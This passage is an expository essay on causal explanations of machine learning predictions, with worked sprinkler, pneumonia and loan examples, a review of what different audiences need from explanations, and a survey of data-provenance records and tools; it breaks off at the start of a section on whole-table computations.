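# Causal explanations of machine learning outputs, from data provenance to predictions

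## What a causal explanation of a prediction has to cover

A machine learning model is a function that turns a row of values about a case into an output, such as a risk score, a price or a yes-or-no answer. Developers fit the function to past cases instead of writing it by hand, and with many models nobody can tell from the fitted function why a given row led to a given output. A causal explanation of an output names the things that would have changed the output had they been different. Some of these are values in the row, while others arise earlier, from how people collected and processed the data and which past cases they used to fit the function.

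Most research on explaining models stops at the row. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, went through earlier surveys of the field and found that the majority concentrate on predictions, while only a few deal with the data. (Three of the five authors work for a software company, JADBio, so they have some stake in the wider view.)

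### From collection to prediction

The first step is collection, in which someone measures, asks or copies something to produce a collected field, such as a pulse, a monthly income or a date of birth. People or scripts then clean the fields by dropping duplicates, filling gaps and converting units, and join them by matching records about the same person from different tables. In feature construction, a developer computes the model's inputs, called features. A feature may be an unchanged collected field or a value computed from several fields, such as a ratio of two amounts. These steps form the pipeline, which produces a table. Training fits a function to a table of past cases with known outcomes, and prediction applies that function to a new row.

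Papers divide the sequence of steps differently. *Machine Learning Pipeline for Software Engineering* (2025) treats cleaning and feature construction as one stage and counts training as part of the pipeline, while *Using Small Language Models to Reverse-Engineer Machine Learning Pipelines Structures* (2026) adds separate stages for evaluating the model and saving the results. A choice at any of these steps can change the output, which matters more than how the steps are divided.

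*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models trained on the records of pneumonia patients to predict their probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The data covered 14,199 patients and had 46 features, including age, heart rate, lab results and chest x-ray findings. At some point, someone had entered a heart rate of 0 for every patient whose pulse was considered normal or had not been measured. This applied to 91% of the patients, and the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120.

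The 0 affects a prediction in two ways. It is in the new patient's row when a doctor asks for a prediction, and it was in thousands of training rows, where it determined how the model treats a 0. Preparation steps usually affect predictions in both ways, so an explanation that starts from the finished row misses the effect through training.

People can also be at both the start and the end of the causal chain. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) follows one person's features and outcome into a sample, which developers split into training and test data. The developers then apply the trained function to new people, whose records may enter the next sample, so decisions made with one model can be part of the cause of a later one.

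### Observing, setting and looking back

An intervention, usually written do(X = x), sets a variable X to the value x from outside. This can give different numbers from observing that X has the value x. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the example, the season affects how much a lawn sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both of these affect how slippery the pavement is.

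The numbers in this example are invented. Half of all days fall in a dry season, when the sprinkler runs on 80% of days and it rains on 10%. The other half fall in a wet season, when the sprinkler runs on 20% of days and it rains on 60%. Within each season, whether the sprinkler runs is independent of whether it rains. The pavement is slippery whenever it rains or the sprinkler runs.

Four fifths of the days on which the sprinkler happened to be off are wet-season days, so it rained, and the pavement was slippery, on 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% of them. If the farmer instead turns the sprinkler off every day, whatever the season, the days are an even mix of the two seasons, and the pavement is slippery on 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% of them. Observing that the sprinkler is off gives a higher figure than setting it to off because a sprinkler that happens to be off is evidence of the wet season,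 while one the farmer switches off regardless of season is not.

Getting to 35% took more than a count of days. It took the knowledge that season drives the sprinkler and that the sprinkler does not drive the rain. A structural causal model writes such knowledge down as a set of equations, one for each variable, stating how its direct causes and some noise produce it:

- season = noise₁
- sprinkler = f(season, noise₂)
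- rain = g(season, noise₃)
- slippery = rain or sprinkler

The noise term in each equation stands for everything else that affects the variable. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) defines an intervention as replacing one variable's equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. In general, we cannot infer the direction of the arrows in a causal diagram from data alone. Kaddour and colleagues point out that a diagram in which slipperiness leads to rain can adequately describe the observed frequencies, and only knowledge of pavements and weather rules it out as a causal account.

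To answer a counterfactual question about a particular case, we keep what is known about the case, change one thing and work out the consequences. Suppose that yesterday the sprinkler ran, there was no rain, and the pavement was slippery. With the sprinkler off, the pavement would not have been slippery, because there would still have been no rain and nothing else in the model makes pavements slippery. The 35%, by contrast, applied to days in general. When people ask why a model gave *them* a particular output, they nearly always want a counterfactual answer.

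### Compared with what?

The philosopher James Woodward developed a stricter form of the idea that a cause is something whose change would change the outcome. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021) applies it to machine learning. On this view, an account that treats X as a cause of Y must be at least roughly accurate and must give the actual value of Y when X is set to its actual value. There must also be another possible value of X that would change Y, and the account must give the resulting value of Y correctly.

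This last condition means that every explanation involves an alternative, so Watson takes the basic question to be why the model predicted this outcome *rather than* another. In his example, a model unexpectedly diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease. If the model does not give that diagnosis for the same record with a lower heart rate, then heart rate is causally responsible for the prediction.

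The explanation of a prediction depends on the alternative it is compared with. One of the pneumonia models is largely a sum of terms, most of them for a single feature. Its age term runs from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over, and having cancer also raises the score. An 85-year-old patient with cancer scores higher than an otherwise identical 45-year-old entirely because of her age, and higher than an otherwise identical 85-year-old without cancer entirely because of the cancer. Both explanations are correct, but "she scored high because of her age" is incomplete without the comparison.

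The alternative need not be a single case. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) describes two common set-ups. One compares the case with a fixed baseline, and the other compares its output with the average output, keeping some feature values and averaging over the rest. How to do that averaging is itself a causal question, and the answer affects Shapley values, a popular way of dividing the difference among the features.

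### The model, the training and the world

The question "Why did this patient get a low risk score?" can mean three things, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask what one would have to change to answer each.

The model question is what made the model give this output, and we can answer it by holding the model fixed and changing its inputs. This is unusually easy for a causal question. Watson notes that the standard obstacles to causal inference do not apply if a model does not retrain between queries, involves no random sampling and is open to anyone who wants to query it. There are then no hidden common causes, and we can observe a counterfactual by running it. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes work on this question that scores the input features from work that scores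 internal parts of the model, such as single neurons.

The training question is what made the model become one that gives this output. It can be answered by changing something before or during training, retraining the model, and putting the same row through it. The change might be to a set of training records, as in training-data attribution, to a cleaning rule, or to the choice of features. Zhang and colleagues rightly stress that methods for features and methods for training data rest on the same few techniques, such as removing something and measuring the difference. This may be part of the reason people confuse the answers, since a similar calculation gives a score to "your income" in one case and to "these 400 past borrowers" in the other.

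The world question is what causes the predicted outcome, such as a death, an illness or a missed payment. Answering it requires changing something in the world, or having good grounds to say what would happen if someone did. A model built for prediction does not supply those grounds. According to *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011), the function in predictive modelling captures an association between inputs and outcome, and modellers often construct it from the data, whereas in explanatory modelling they construct it from a causal theory so that they can use the estimated relationship to test causal hypotheses.

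The three questions have different answers for the pneumonia data. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project to predict pneumonia deaths found that a rule-based system had learned that a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying. Later models by Caruana and colleagues learned the same pattern. The answer to the model question is that changing asthma from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk. The answer to the training question is that patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. On the world question, Caruana and colleagues state that asthmatics with pneumonia run a much higher risk if they are not hospitalised.

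None of the 46 features records the treatment a patient went on to receive, although all the answers depend on it. This gap was dangerous because a low score would have been a reason to send asthmatics home, away from the care that had produced it. The model was right about patients treated as in the past, but the hospital wanted to know what would happen if it treated them differently.

In the 1990s project, a neural network did much better than logistic regression on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. (AUC measures how well a model ranks the patients who die above those who survive; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The researchers chose logistic regression anyway, because they knew ways to repair the asthma problem in the network but could not tell what other problems like it the network contained. The readable model of 2015 fully answered the model question, but not the world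 question. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care is again the reason, but say that establishing this would take further investigation.

In other cases a feature matters for explaining the prediction but not for explaining the outcome. Martin and Haufe give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simplified equation, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 after no breakfast points to diabetes, but the same reading after 100 units of carbohydrate is what breakfast alone would produce. For a given reading, a good model will therefore estimate a lower probability of diabetes the more carbohydrates the patient ate, although in the example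 breakfast neither causes nor prevents the disease.

The reverse also happens. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant and shows that a feature can be irrelevant in one sense but not another. In one example, X determines M and M determines Y. Changing X in the world changes Y, but X adds no information about Y once M is known, so the best possible model can leave X out. Another example has two identical columns, x₁ and x₂. The functions x₂ and ½x₁ + ½x₂ give the same output on every real row, but when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. Whether x₁ matters to the model therefore depends on which function training produced, and accuracy can't be used to tell which one it was because both fit the data equally well.

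### A loan decision in numbers

In a toy lending example, the chain is small enough to work through by hand. The lender collects two fields, income A and debt payment B, both in thousands of euros a month. Feature construction keeps A and replaces B with the ratio R = B/A, the share of income that goes to debt, so B reaches the model only through R. The model's score is 10A − 100R, and the lender approves a loan if the score is 0 or more.

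| | Applicant | Comparison applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income A (collected field and feature) | 2 | 4 |
| Debt payment B (collected field) | 1 | 1 |
| Ratio R = B/A (feature) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score 10A − 100R | 20 − 50 = −30 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Decision | refused | approved |

The equations for R and the score are exact because the lender wrote the first and can read the second from the model. They do not show whether a higher income makes anyone more likely to repay, or which past loans led to the weights 10 and −100.

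## Deciding who needs the explanation and which question it answers

A refused loan applicant, the developer who built the scoring model and an official who supervises the lender can all ask why the lender refused the loan. The developer may want to know which inputs pulled the score down to −30, the applicant whether the lender has the right figure for the debt payment, and the official why the lender uses a debt ratio at all. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, complain that researchers often define a measure of feature importance and write an algorithm to compute it with little attention to who will read the result and what those readers want.

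### What one can extract from a model

*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) defines the field as "the extraction of relevant knowledge from a machine-learning model". This knowledge is about relationships in the data or learned by the model, and it is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. In the paper's example, a doctor diagnosing one patient and an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race need quite different knowledge.

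The words "or that the model has learned" are missing from the group's preprint from the start of the same year, *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), which mentions only relationships in the data. They matter because a model can miss those relationships. An explanation can also misrepresent what the model learned, so Murdoch and colleagues distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the explanation captures what the model learned. A perfect description of a bad model is useful to someone who has to repair the model, but it reveals little about borrowers or patients.

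According to Murdoch and colleagues, interpretations have helped developers evaluate models, find what to repair and build trust with domain experts. Scientists can use interpretations to find candidate relationships, which they can examine with causal methods and experiments. They need the experiments because interpretation techniques cannot verify whether a relationship is causal. Murdoch and colleagues also warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes when the data or the model changes slightly.

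However, the model does not contain everything people want to know. Suppose the debt payment of 1 in the loan example belongs to another customer with the same name. The model outputs −30 for that row whether the 1 is right or wrong, so nobody can find the mistake by examining the model. The weight of −100 on the ratio does not show why a developer chose a ratio, or who approved it. An applicant who wants a different decision also needs to know who has the authority to change it, and whether she can do anything herself to change it (researchers call such an action recourse).

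Murdoch and colleagues narrowed the definition deliberately. They note that "interpreting data" in the broad sense covers everything from designing an experiment to drawing charts, which would make interpretability hard to distinguish from applied statistics. They also say that a mismatch between the collected data and the population of interest limits how far an interpretation generalises. But they treat the problem, the data and the audience as context for choosing a method, whereas an applicant whose file contains a stranger's debt needs an explanation of the data.

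### One weight, several questions

Even questions that seem to be about the model can require outside knowledge. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiring model that puts a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using a link between sex and work performance in the training data. Or it may be using sex to correct another feature, as the diabetes model did with breakfast, in which case the weight makes the output *less* dependent on sex. A regulator would want to know which is happening, but the weight alone doesn't settle it, so someone also has to know how the data arose.

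They then compare what three people might want:

- A regulator wants to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions.
- A physician wants to be sure that a clinical model does not rely on confounded features with no biological relevance.
- A developer wants the full set of features the model uses, so as to drop the rest.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that no single explanation can answer all three questions and that no current method serves all three purposes at once. The first claim is hard to dispute, since a complete list of the features a model uses doesn't establish whether one of them has an undue effect. The second is a sweeping claim about a large field, supported mostly by mathematical analysis of small constructed examples in which many popular methods give importance to a feature with no statistical link to the outcome. Haufe has also helped develop methods that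 avoid this error under stated conditions, so he is not a neutral judge of the others. Still, the paper presents even the methods he helped develop as starting points for most purposes.

Their remedy is to first establish what people need to know, through interviews, questionnaires and panels, and only then define a formal problem and design a method for it. A few researchers have conducted such interviews.

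### What people ask when they can ask anything

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people with little or no experience of AI ask whatever they liked about a system, and one of the researchers answered aloud. Explanation studies usually show people a prepared explanation instead.

Half of the participants were job-seekers, personnel counsellors and others whom the researchers recruited through an employment agency. They heard about an algorithm that a company had built to predict the job prospects of unemployed people in Austria, which never put it into live use. The other half were mostly retired people, along with two care workers and a doctor. They heard about a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they had 15 minutes to ask their own questions and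 another 15 with a list of questions that other researchers had compiled with AI practitioners.

The researchers sorted the questions into four groups. The largest, with 187, was about the system's specifications, such as its features, outputs and errors. Another 89 were about how people would use the system, 69 about its context, such as the intention behind it, and 43 about the data. (The subtotals for context add up to 78, apparently because the stated total omits nine ethical questions.) These counts may overstate the demand for technical explanation, because many of the questions about specifications, and most of those about data, came up only after participants had seen the practitioners' list.

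The resulting catalogue, the XAI (explainable AI) Novice Question Bank, has 26 typical questions. Eleven of them, all about data or specifications, were already on the practitioners' list. The 13 questions about context and use are all new. They include what the intention behind the system is, who is responsible for deploying it, how it fits into existing structures, and how people could misuse it. A team that takes its questions only from practitioners would therefore miss about half of this catalogue.

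Participants rarely asked some of the new questions, with four about responsibility and two about misuse, compared with 18 about intention and 28 about how the system would fit into an organisation, including how to get an error corrected. The questions depended on the system. Of the 31 questions about features, 28 were about the employment algorithm, while 30 of the 31 questions about practical operation were about the wristband, such as whether one can shower with it. The researchers connect this with perceived risk. People who saw high risks wanted to know why an institution would introduce the system, while people who saw low risks asked how it worked.

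A question about a feature can become a question about a choice someone made, as happened in one exchange between a personnel counsellor and a researcher. The counsellor asked what the feature "regional labor market" meant. The researcher explained that it described how many jobs were available in a part of the city, but that it was also a proxy for where a person lived. The counsellor called this quite discriminatory and later voted against the system. The counsellor could not have learned this from an importance score, because it required knowing how someone had constructed the feature and what else it represented.

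After the explanations, four participants rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower, while confidence in the decision rose for nine. The lower ratings may be healthy, since earlier research found that people can feel less sure of their understanding as they learn more. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Others seem to have rated themselves generously from the start. An 80-year-old participant justified a high rating by mentioning media reports about AI. The researchers didn't test anyone's actual understanding, so we can't know whose ratings were accurate.

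The study is small, and all the participants came from one region. They also acted as voters deciding whether to adopt a system, not as people who had just received a bad score. I expect a refused applicant to ask more about her own record and less about the system's purpose, though this study can't confirm it.

### Describing people by what they know and want

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is too crude to list roles and give each one its own explanation. One scheme it criticises has a category for "consumers" of a model, which could include both a doctor and her patient, although they have very different medical knowledge. Other schemes assume that only developers need detail about individual cases, but an auditor who is not an expert in machine learning may need it too. Nearly everyone involved may want to know whether a model is biased.

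"Beyond Expertise and Roles" proposes describing a person's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (textbook theories), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience and values). Each kind can concern machine learning, the domain of the data, or the wider setting, which the paper calls the milieu, giving nine combinations. The paper divides needs into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives that serve those goals, and the immediate tasks a person carries out with an explanation.

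A refused loan applicant may know nothing about model training but know exactly which months her employer paid late. This is personal knowledge about the data domain, and it may be the best available evidence that the income figure the lender collected is wrong. If her goal is to get the loan, her objective might be to contest that figure, and her immediate task would be to compare the lender's record with her payslips. Classifying her as a "novice" would get her a simpler chart, but she needs the record for this task.

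Suresh and colleagues tested the framework by coding 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users, and reported that it could consistently describe the people and needs in them. This is evidence that the vocabulary is wide enough, but coding papers can't show whether explanations designed with it work better for the people who receive them.

Some interview evidence supports not treating roles as fixed. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes a study by Hoffman and colleagues in which people took on the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. The interviewees also valued being able to talk to the development team and to practitioners they trusted, so for some questions the right explanation method is to put people in touch with someone who can answer.

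### Telling people about the training data

Of the things an account of the model leaves out, the training data are the easiest to describe to outsiders, because developers often already have some documentation of them. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) turned such documentation into questions and answers for ordinary users, covering how the data were collected, the demographics of the people in them, recommended uses, potential issues and general information.

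They first interviewed 17 people about an early version. All of them liked the idea, and 16 thought that it could affect their trust in a system. The two machine learning experts in the group had reservations. They worried that others would not understand the material, and one feared that a tab listing known issues would make people complain regardless of whether the system was fair. (This is also a fairly good argument *for* the tab.)

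In the main study, 27 people looked at explanations for four imaginary systems: one that recommends bail decisions, one that recognises facial expressions, one that assesses university applicants and one that identifies speakers. Nine participants had some training in machine learning, eight had a technical background without it, and ten had neither. The explanations for the bail and facial-expression systems contained red flags such as small samples and unbalanced demographics, while the data for the other two looked fairly balanced.

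| | Balanced data | Data with red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Median trust (scale 6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Median perceived fairness (scale 4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the participants' expertise had no significant effect on any rating. In the interviews, 21 of the 27 said the explanations helped them judge fairness at least to some extent, and 18 named the demographics as the most influential part.

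These results are encouraging, but the study can't separate the effect of the red flags from the effect of the scenario. The red flags always appeared with the bail and facial-expression systems and never with the other two, and people may trust a machine less with bail than with university admissions. To cover more scenarios, the researchers also left out a group that saw the systems without any explanation. The interviews help, because 22 participants said that the contents of the explanations had affected their trust, and several could point to the details responsible.

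The other five said that the mere presence of an explanation raised their trust, because they took it as a sign that the organisation was being open. This is a problem if the explanation is meant to help catch bad systems, since an organisation with poor data could gain some of the same trust by publishing a description of that data.

A description of the whole dataset also has limited use for explaining a single decision. One participant said that if a university rejected them, they would check the share of Indian students in the data and suspect the model if it were 1%. That suspicion is reasonable, but a small share does not show that the model performs worse for Indian applicants, or that this applicant would have been admitted with a different dataset. To find out, someone would have to measure the model's errors for that group or retrain it on different data.

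*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) is based on interviews with ten practitioners in high-risk fields about explanations that trace an output to training records. The interviews confirmed that data quality is often the most important factor in a model's performance. Yet developers relied mainly on their own experience to choose data, and the tracing methods were so little known that no participant used them. End users did not necessarily prioritize training data, although they were open to hearing about it.

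Before collecting data, people decide what to predict and what to collect. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) proposes explaining how a system came about, including the assumptions that developers take for granted, so that people can contest its decisions. This kind of explanation comes closest to addressing the counsellor's objection about the labour market feature, and a developer can't generate it by running a program.

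### When less is enough

All this could make a very long document, and there are good reasons not to give it to everyone. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected applicant who receives a list of the top 100 features when the useful thing to know is that $200 more income would have been enough. They warn that detail that suits developers can overwhelm others, and that a convincing explanation can lead people to follow a wrong output. Their perspective paper reports no experiment, but Haufe and colleagues point to a growing number of studies in which providing explanations did not correlate with how well people and the AI performed together. The trust that explanations produced did not correlate with how good the AI was, either.

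Earlier user studies also had mixed results. Schmude and colleagues describe one on a financial robo-adviser, in which explanations made with SHAP, a popular tool that scores features, neither improved users' understanding nor helped them trust the system to the right degree. They also describe a study in which interactive explanations improved lay people's comprehension and a later one that failed to reproduce this, possibly because the tasks were different (student admissions in one and car insurance in the other).

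In *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2023) acknowledge that explanations of training data can also do harm. In their earlier study, 22 of 27 participants saw no need for these explanations in low-stakes systems such as video recommendations, but all 27 wanted them available when the stakes were high.

A short explanation can also mislead. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan, but doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model, but the lender gives the one it prefers, and she can't know there was another. What an explanation leaves out should therefore depend on her question, and someone other than the lender should be able to see the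 rest.

For debugging, an extracted pattern may be enough. Haufe and colleagues mention a case in which explanation methods helped researchers discover that a watermark in images was a confounder. A developer who sees a model responding to a watermark can remove it from the images, retrain the model and check whether the predictions are still accurate, without knowing who put it there. The explanation only has to be good enough to suggest an experiment, because the results will show whether it was wrong.

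The knowledge-extraction view suits developers well mainly because they can change the inputs or retrain the model and look at the result. A refused applicant usually can't even rerun the model with a corrected income. A developer can treat an explanation as a hint to test, but the applicant has to take it as final unless somebody else checks it.

### Matching questions to evidence

Winikoff and colleagues offer a form that an organisation can use to specify or assess what a system can explain. Some items cover whether the source code and training data are available, and whether the developers and trusted domain experts can be reached. For systems that depend on data, the form also covers the data's source, quality checks, processing and known limitations. It also lists types of question that a system might be able to answer about a case, including "why?", "what if?", "how to be?" (which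 changes to the inputs would bring about a given outcome) and "how to still be?" (which changes would leave the outcome as it is).

The table below is narrower and starts from the person asking. It uses roles despite the objections of Suresh and colleagues, because a team usually knows who is asking before it knows what that person understands. The table is best read by question first and role second. For example, a loan officer who suspects an error in a customer's file is asking the affected person's question and needs the same evidence. "Decision maker" covers both the employee who acts on an output and the manager who decides whether to adopt the system.

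| Who asks | Question | Link of the chain | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which features produce this output, and is one of them there by mistake? | From features through the model to the output; for a repair, also training | Outputs for changed inputs with the model held fixed; a retrained model without the suspected fault |
| Domain expert | Does this pattern reflect how people come to default or fall ill, or how we treated them in the past? | From the world to the collected fields and the training table | Knowledge of how the data arose, written down as causal assumptions; an experiment where one is possible |
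| Decision maker | How far can I rely on this output for a case like this one? | From the output to the decision | Error rates on recent, similar cases; a list of situations in which the system should not be used |
| Affected person | Are the data about me right, and what could I do to change the decision? | From collected fields to features and output, then the decision | The person's own record with its sources; a new output after any correction; an action within the person's power; the name of someone who can change the decision |
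| Auditor or regulator | Does a protected attribute unduly affect decisions, and who chose the features that carry it? | The whole chain, including choices made before collection | Records of who decided what and why; independent tests on the model; an account of how the attribute relates to the other features and the outcome |

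## Recording where the data and features came from

Data provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. The applicant whose file may contain a stranger's debt, and whoever has to correct any error, need to know where the 1 in her row came from. A lender has to record provenance while the pipeline runs, because the finished table rarely contains enough information to reconstruct it later.

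Chapman, Lauro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance*, use a table of four customers that makes the problem easy to see:

| Customer | Gender | Age | Zip code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | F | 24 | 98567 |
| 241 | M | 28 | missing |
| 375 | C | missing | 32768 |
| 578 | F | 44 | 32768 |

Suppose a script fills the missing zip code with the most frequent one, 32768, and then keeps only customers under 30. Customer 241 now has the zip code 32768, and the table doesn't mark it as a guess. The script has also removed customers 375 and 578, one because she had no recorded age and the other because she was 44, and the table has no record of either. The heart rates of 0 in the pneumonia data had a similar fault.

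Joins are harder to trace than filters because they don't keep the row numbers. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) describes a tool for pandas, a popular Python library for tables, that traces filters using the row numbers they preserve. For joins, the tool adds identifiers to both input tables before the join runs. Reconstructing the matches afterwards by comparing the contents of rows was much slower on large tables.

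A team that has kept the raw files, the script, the library versions and any random seeds can still make the record later by rerunning the pipeline. The script alone isn't enough. In *Machine Learning Model Explainability supported by Data Explainability*, Oliveira, Duarte and Cordeiro (2024) distinguish prospective provenance, which specifies the steps, from retrospective provenance, which records the steps that actually ran and the environment they ran in. For example, an instruction to fill gaps with the most frequent zip code is prospective provenance, but only a retrospective record shows that the script wrote 32768 into customer 241's row.

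### Entities, activities and agents

Many provenance tools use PROV, a data model published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body. In PROV, an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a row or a single number. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as joining two tables or dividing one number by another. An agent is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an activity.

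Relations connect these. The refused applicant has an income of 2, a debt payment of 1 and a ratio of 0.5, so her record would include:

- *used*: the division used the income 2 and the debt payment 1.
- *wasGeneratedBy*: the ratio 0.5 came out of the division.
- *wasDerivedFrom*: the ratio 0.5 derives from the income 2 and the debt payment 1.
- *wasInvalidatedBy*: the step that dropped the debt column removed the debt payment 1.

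The relations "used" and "wasDerivedFrom" are distinct because, as Chapman and colleagues point out, derivation implies use but not the reverse. For example, a join may read the whole debt file to find the applicant's entry, but her row derives from only one line of it.

If we trace the debt payment further back, we reach the join that matched customers to debts by name, and then the stranger's line in the debt file. If the record includes agents, we can also find the developer who decided that matching by name was good enough. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) recommend recording who collected the data, how and when, as well as a person and a date for every cleaning step, for the labels and for the choice of features. An auditor who asks who chose the debt ratio needs these entries, however detailed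 the record of the numbers is.

### Files, columns, rows and values

Provenance records differ greatly in detail. The toy lender could record its pipeline at any of these levels:

| Level | What the record contains | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| File | The script read the customer file and the debt file and wrote the training table | Which version of the debt file did we use? |
| Column | The ratio comes from income and debt payment | Does any feature depend on a protected attribute? |
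| Row | A training row combines one line of the customer file with one line of the debt file | Whose debt is in this row? |
| Value | This ratio of 0.5 comes from this 2 and this 1 | Did someone collect this income, or did a script fill it in? |

Oliveira and colleagues trained a model to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. They extracted each passenger's last name, used it to count the women and children who shared it, and then deleted the names. The training table contains no names, but even a column-level record shows that one of the model's inputs, the group size, was computed from them.

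Recording provenance at the file level takes the least effort, since an operating system can log which files a program reads and writes. But this log can't help the applicant, because everyone's row came from the same two files.

### How a tool captures single values

Chapman and colleagues looked at the preparation steps in two popular packages, Orange and scikit-learn, and showed that they could express them with a few basic operators. These fall into four classes:

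- *Reduction* removes rows or columns.
- *Augmentation* adds columns computed from existing ones, or adds rows.
- *Transformation* replaces values and leaves the shape of the table alone.
- *Fusion* joins two tables or appends one to the other.

The lender's feature construction is an augmentation that adds the ratio, followed by a reduction that drops the debt payment.

An earlier paper, *Fine-grained Provenance for High-quality Data Science* (Chapman, Missier and colleagues, 2021), explains how to produce a provenance record from operators. Each operator has a template, a small PROV document with blanks. Suppose a script adds an age-range column to the customer table, with "young" for customers under 25 and "adult" for the rest. The tool fills in the template once for each row, so one copy records that customer 113's label "young" derives from the age 24. If the next step drops young customers,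 the tool adds copies of that step's template that mark the values in customer 113's row as invalidated. Because the copies use the same identifiers for the same values, they form a graph that someone can follow from any value in the training table back to the collected fields.

In 2021, analysts had to add calls to the tool in their own scripts. The 2023 version removes almost all of this work by comparing the table before and after each step and inferring the type of operation from the change. This lets it record new kinds of steps, as long as they change the table in one of the known patterns.

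PROLIT, a newer system from the same group, starts from an ordinary pandas script. Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, describe how it works:

1. A large language model identifies the operations in the script and rewrites the script in a standard form, with a description of each operation.
2. PROLIT observes the rewritten script as it runs and records which inputs and outputs belong to each operation.
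3. It stores the result in a graph database, with nodes for values, columns and activities.
4. When a user asks a question in English, a language model translates it into a database query and turns the answer into a short narrative.

A user can limit the volume by asking for a sketch with a few example values for each operation, or for a view with only operations and columns. Gregori, Lazzaro and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-guided platform for multi-granular collection and management of data*, studied publicly available pipelines to work out what such a tool has to handle.

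PROLIT is convenient because a language model rewrites the script, but the graph then describes a run of the rewritten script. It applies to the original only if the rewriting left the script's behaviour unchanged. A team can check this by running both scripts on the same data and comparing the tables they produce. The English answers need checking too, since they could be fluent and still misdescribe a correct graph.

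All these tools work on tables. The text that language models train on needs records of a different kind.

### What happens when a source record disappears

Sometimes a team has to know how removing a source record would change the training table, for example because a customer has withdrawn consent. A list of each row's sources is not enough, because it doesn't show which of them could be removed without losing the row.

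Suppose two credit agencies both report the same debt payment for one customer. The lender joins the customer's record *a* with the agencies' records *b* and *c*, keeps only the income and the payment, and merges identical rows. The result is a single training row that the join could have produced in two ways, from *a* with *b* or from *a* with *c*. Its provenance polynomial is

ab + ac

Multiplication means that the pipeline used the records together, and addition means that either combination is enough to produce the row. To delete a record, we set its letter to 0. Without *b*, the polynomial is a·0 + ac = ac, so the row remains. Deleting *a* gives 0·b + 0·c = 0, which removes the row, as does deleting both *b* and *c*.

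The same expression answers other questions if we put in other values. With 1 for every letter it gives 2, the number of ways in which the pipeline could have produced the row. If we read multiplication as "and" and addition as "or", it becomes a true-or-false formula, *a* and (*b* or *c*), which is true exactly when the row exists. Glavic, Meliou and Roy (2021), in *Trends in Explanations*, give an example of this form, and trace the general framework to work on "provenance semirings" by Green and colleagues in 2007. (A semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic.)

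This account can fail for real scripts. A join in pandas keeps both copies of the row, one with provenance *ab* and the other with *ac*. If the script then removes duplicates and the tool records only the remaining copy, the record will be *ab*, and anyone who deletes *b* will wrongly conclude that the row must be deleted too. Belhajjame and colleagues describe a variant of their index that gives identical rows a single identifier, so a query returns the sources of both.

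### Values that depend on every row

Row lineage works well for filters and joins, where each output row comes from one or a few input rows. It fails when a step computes something from the whole table.

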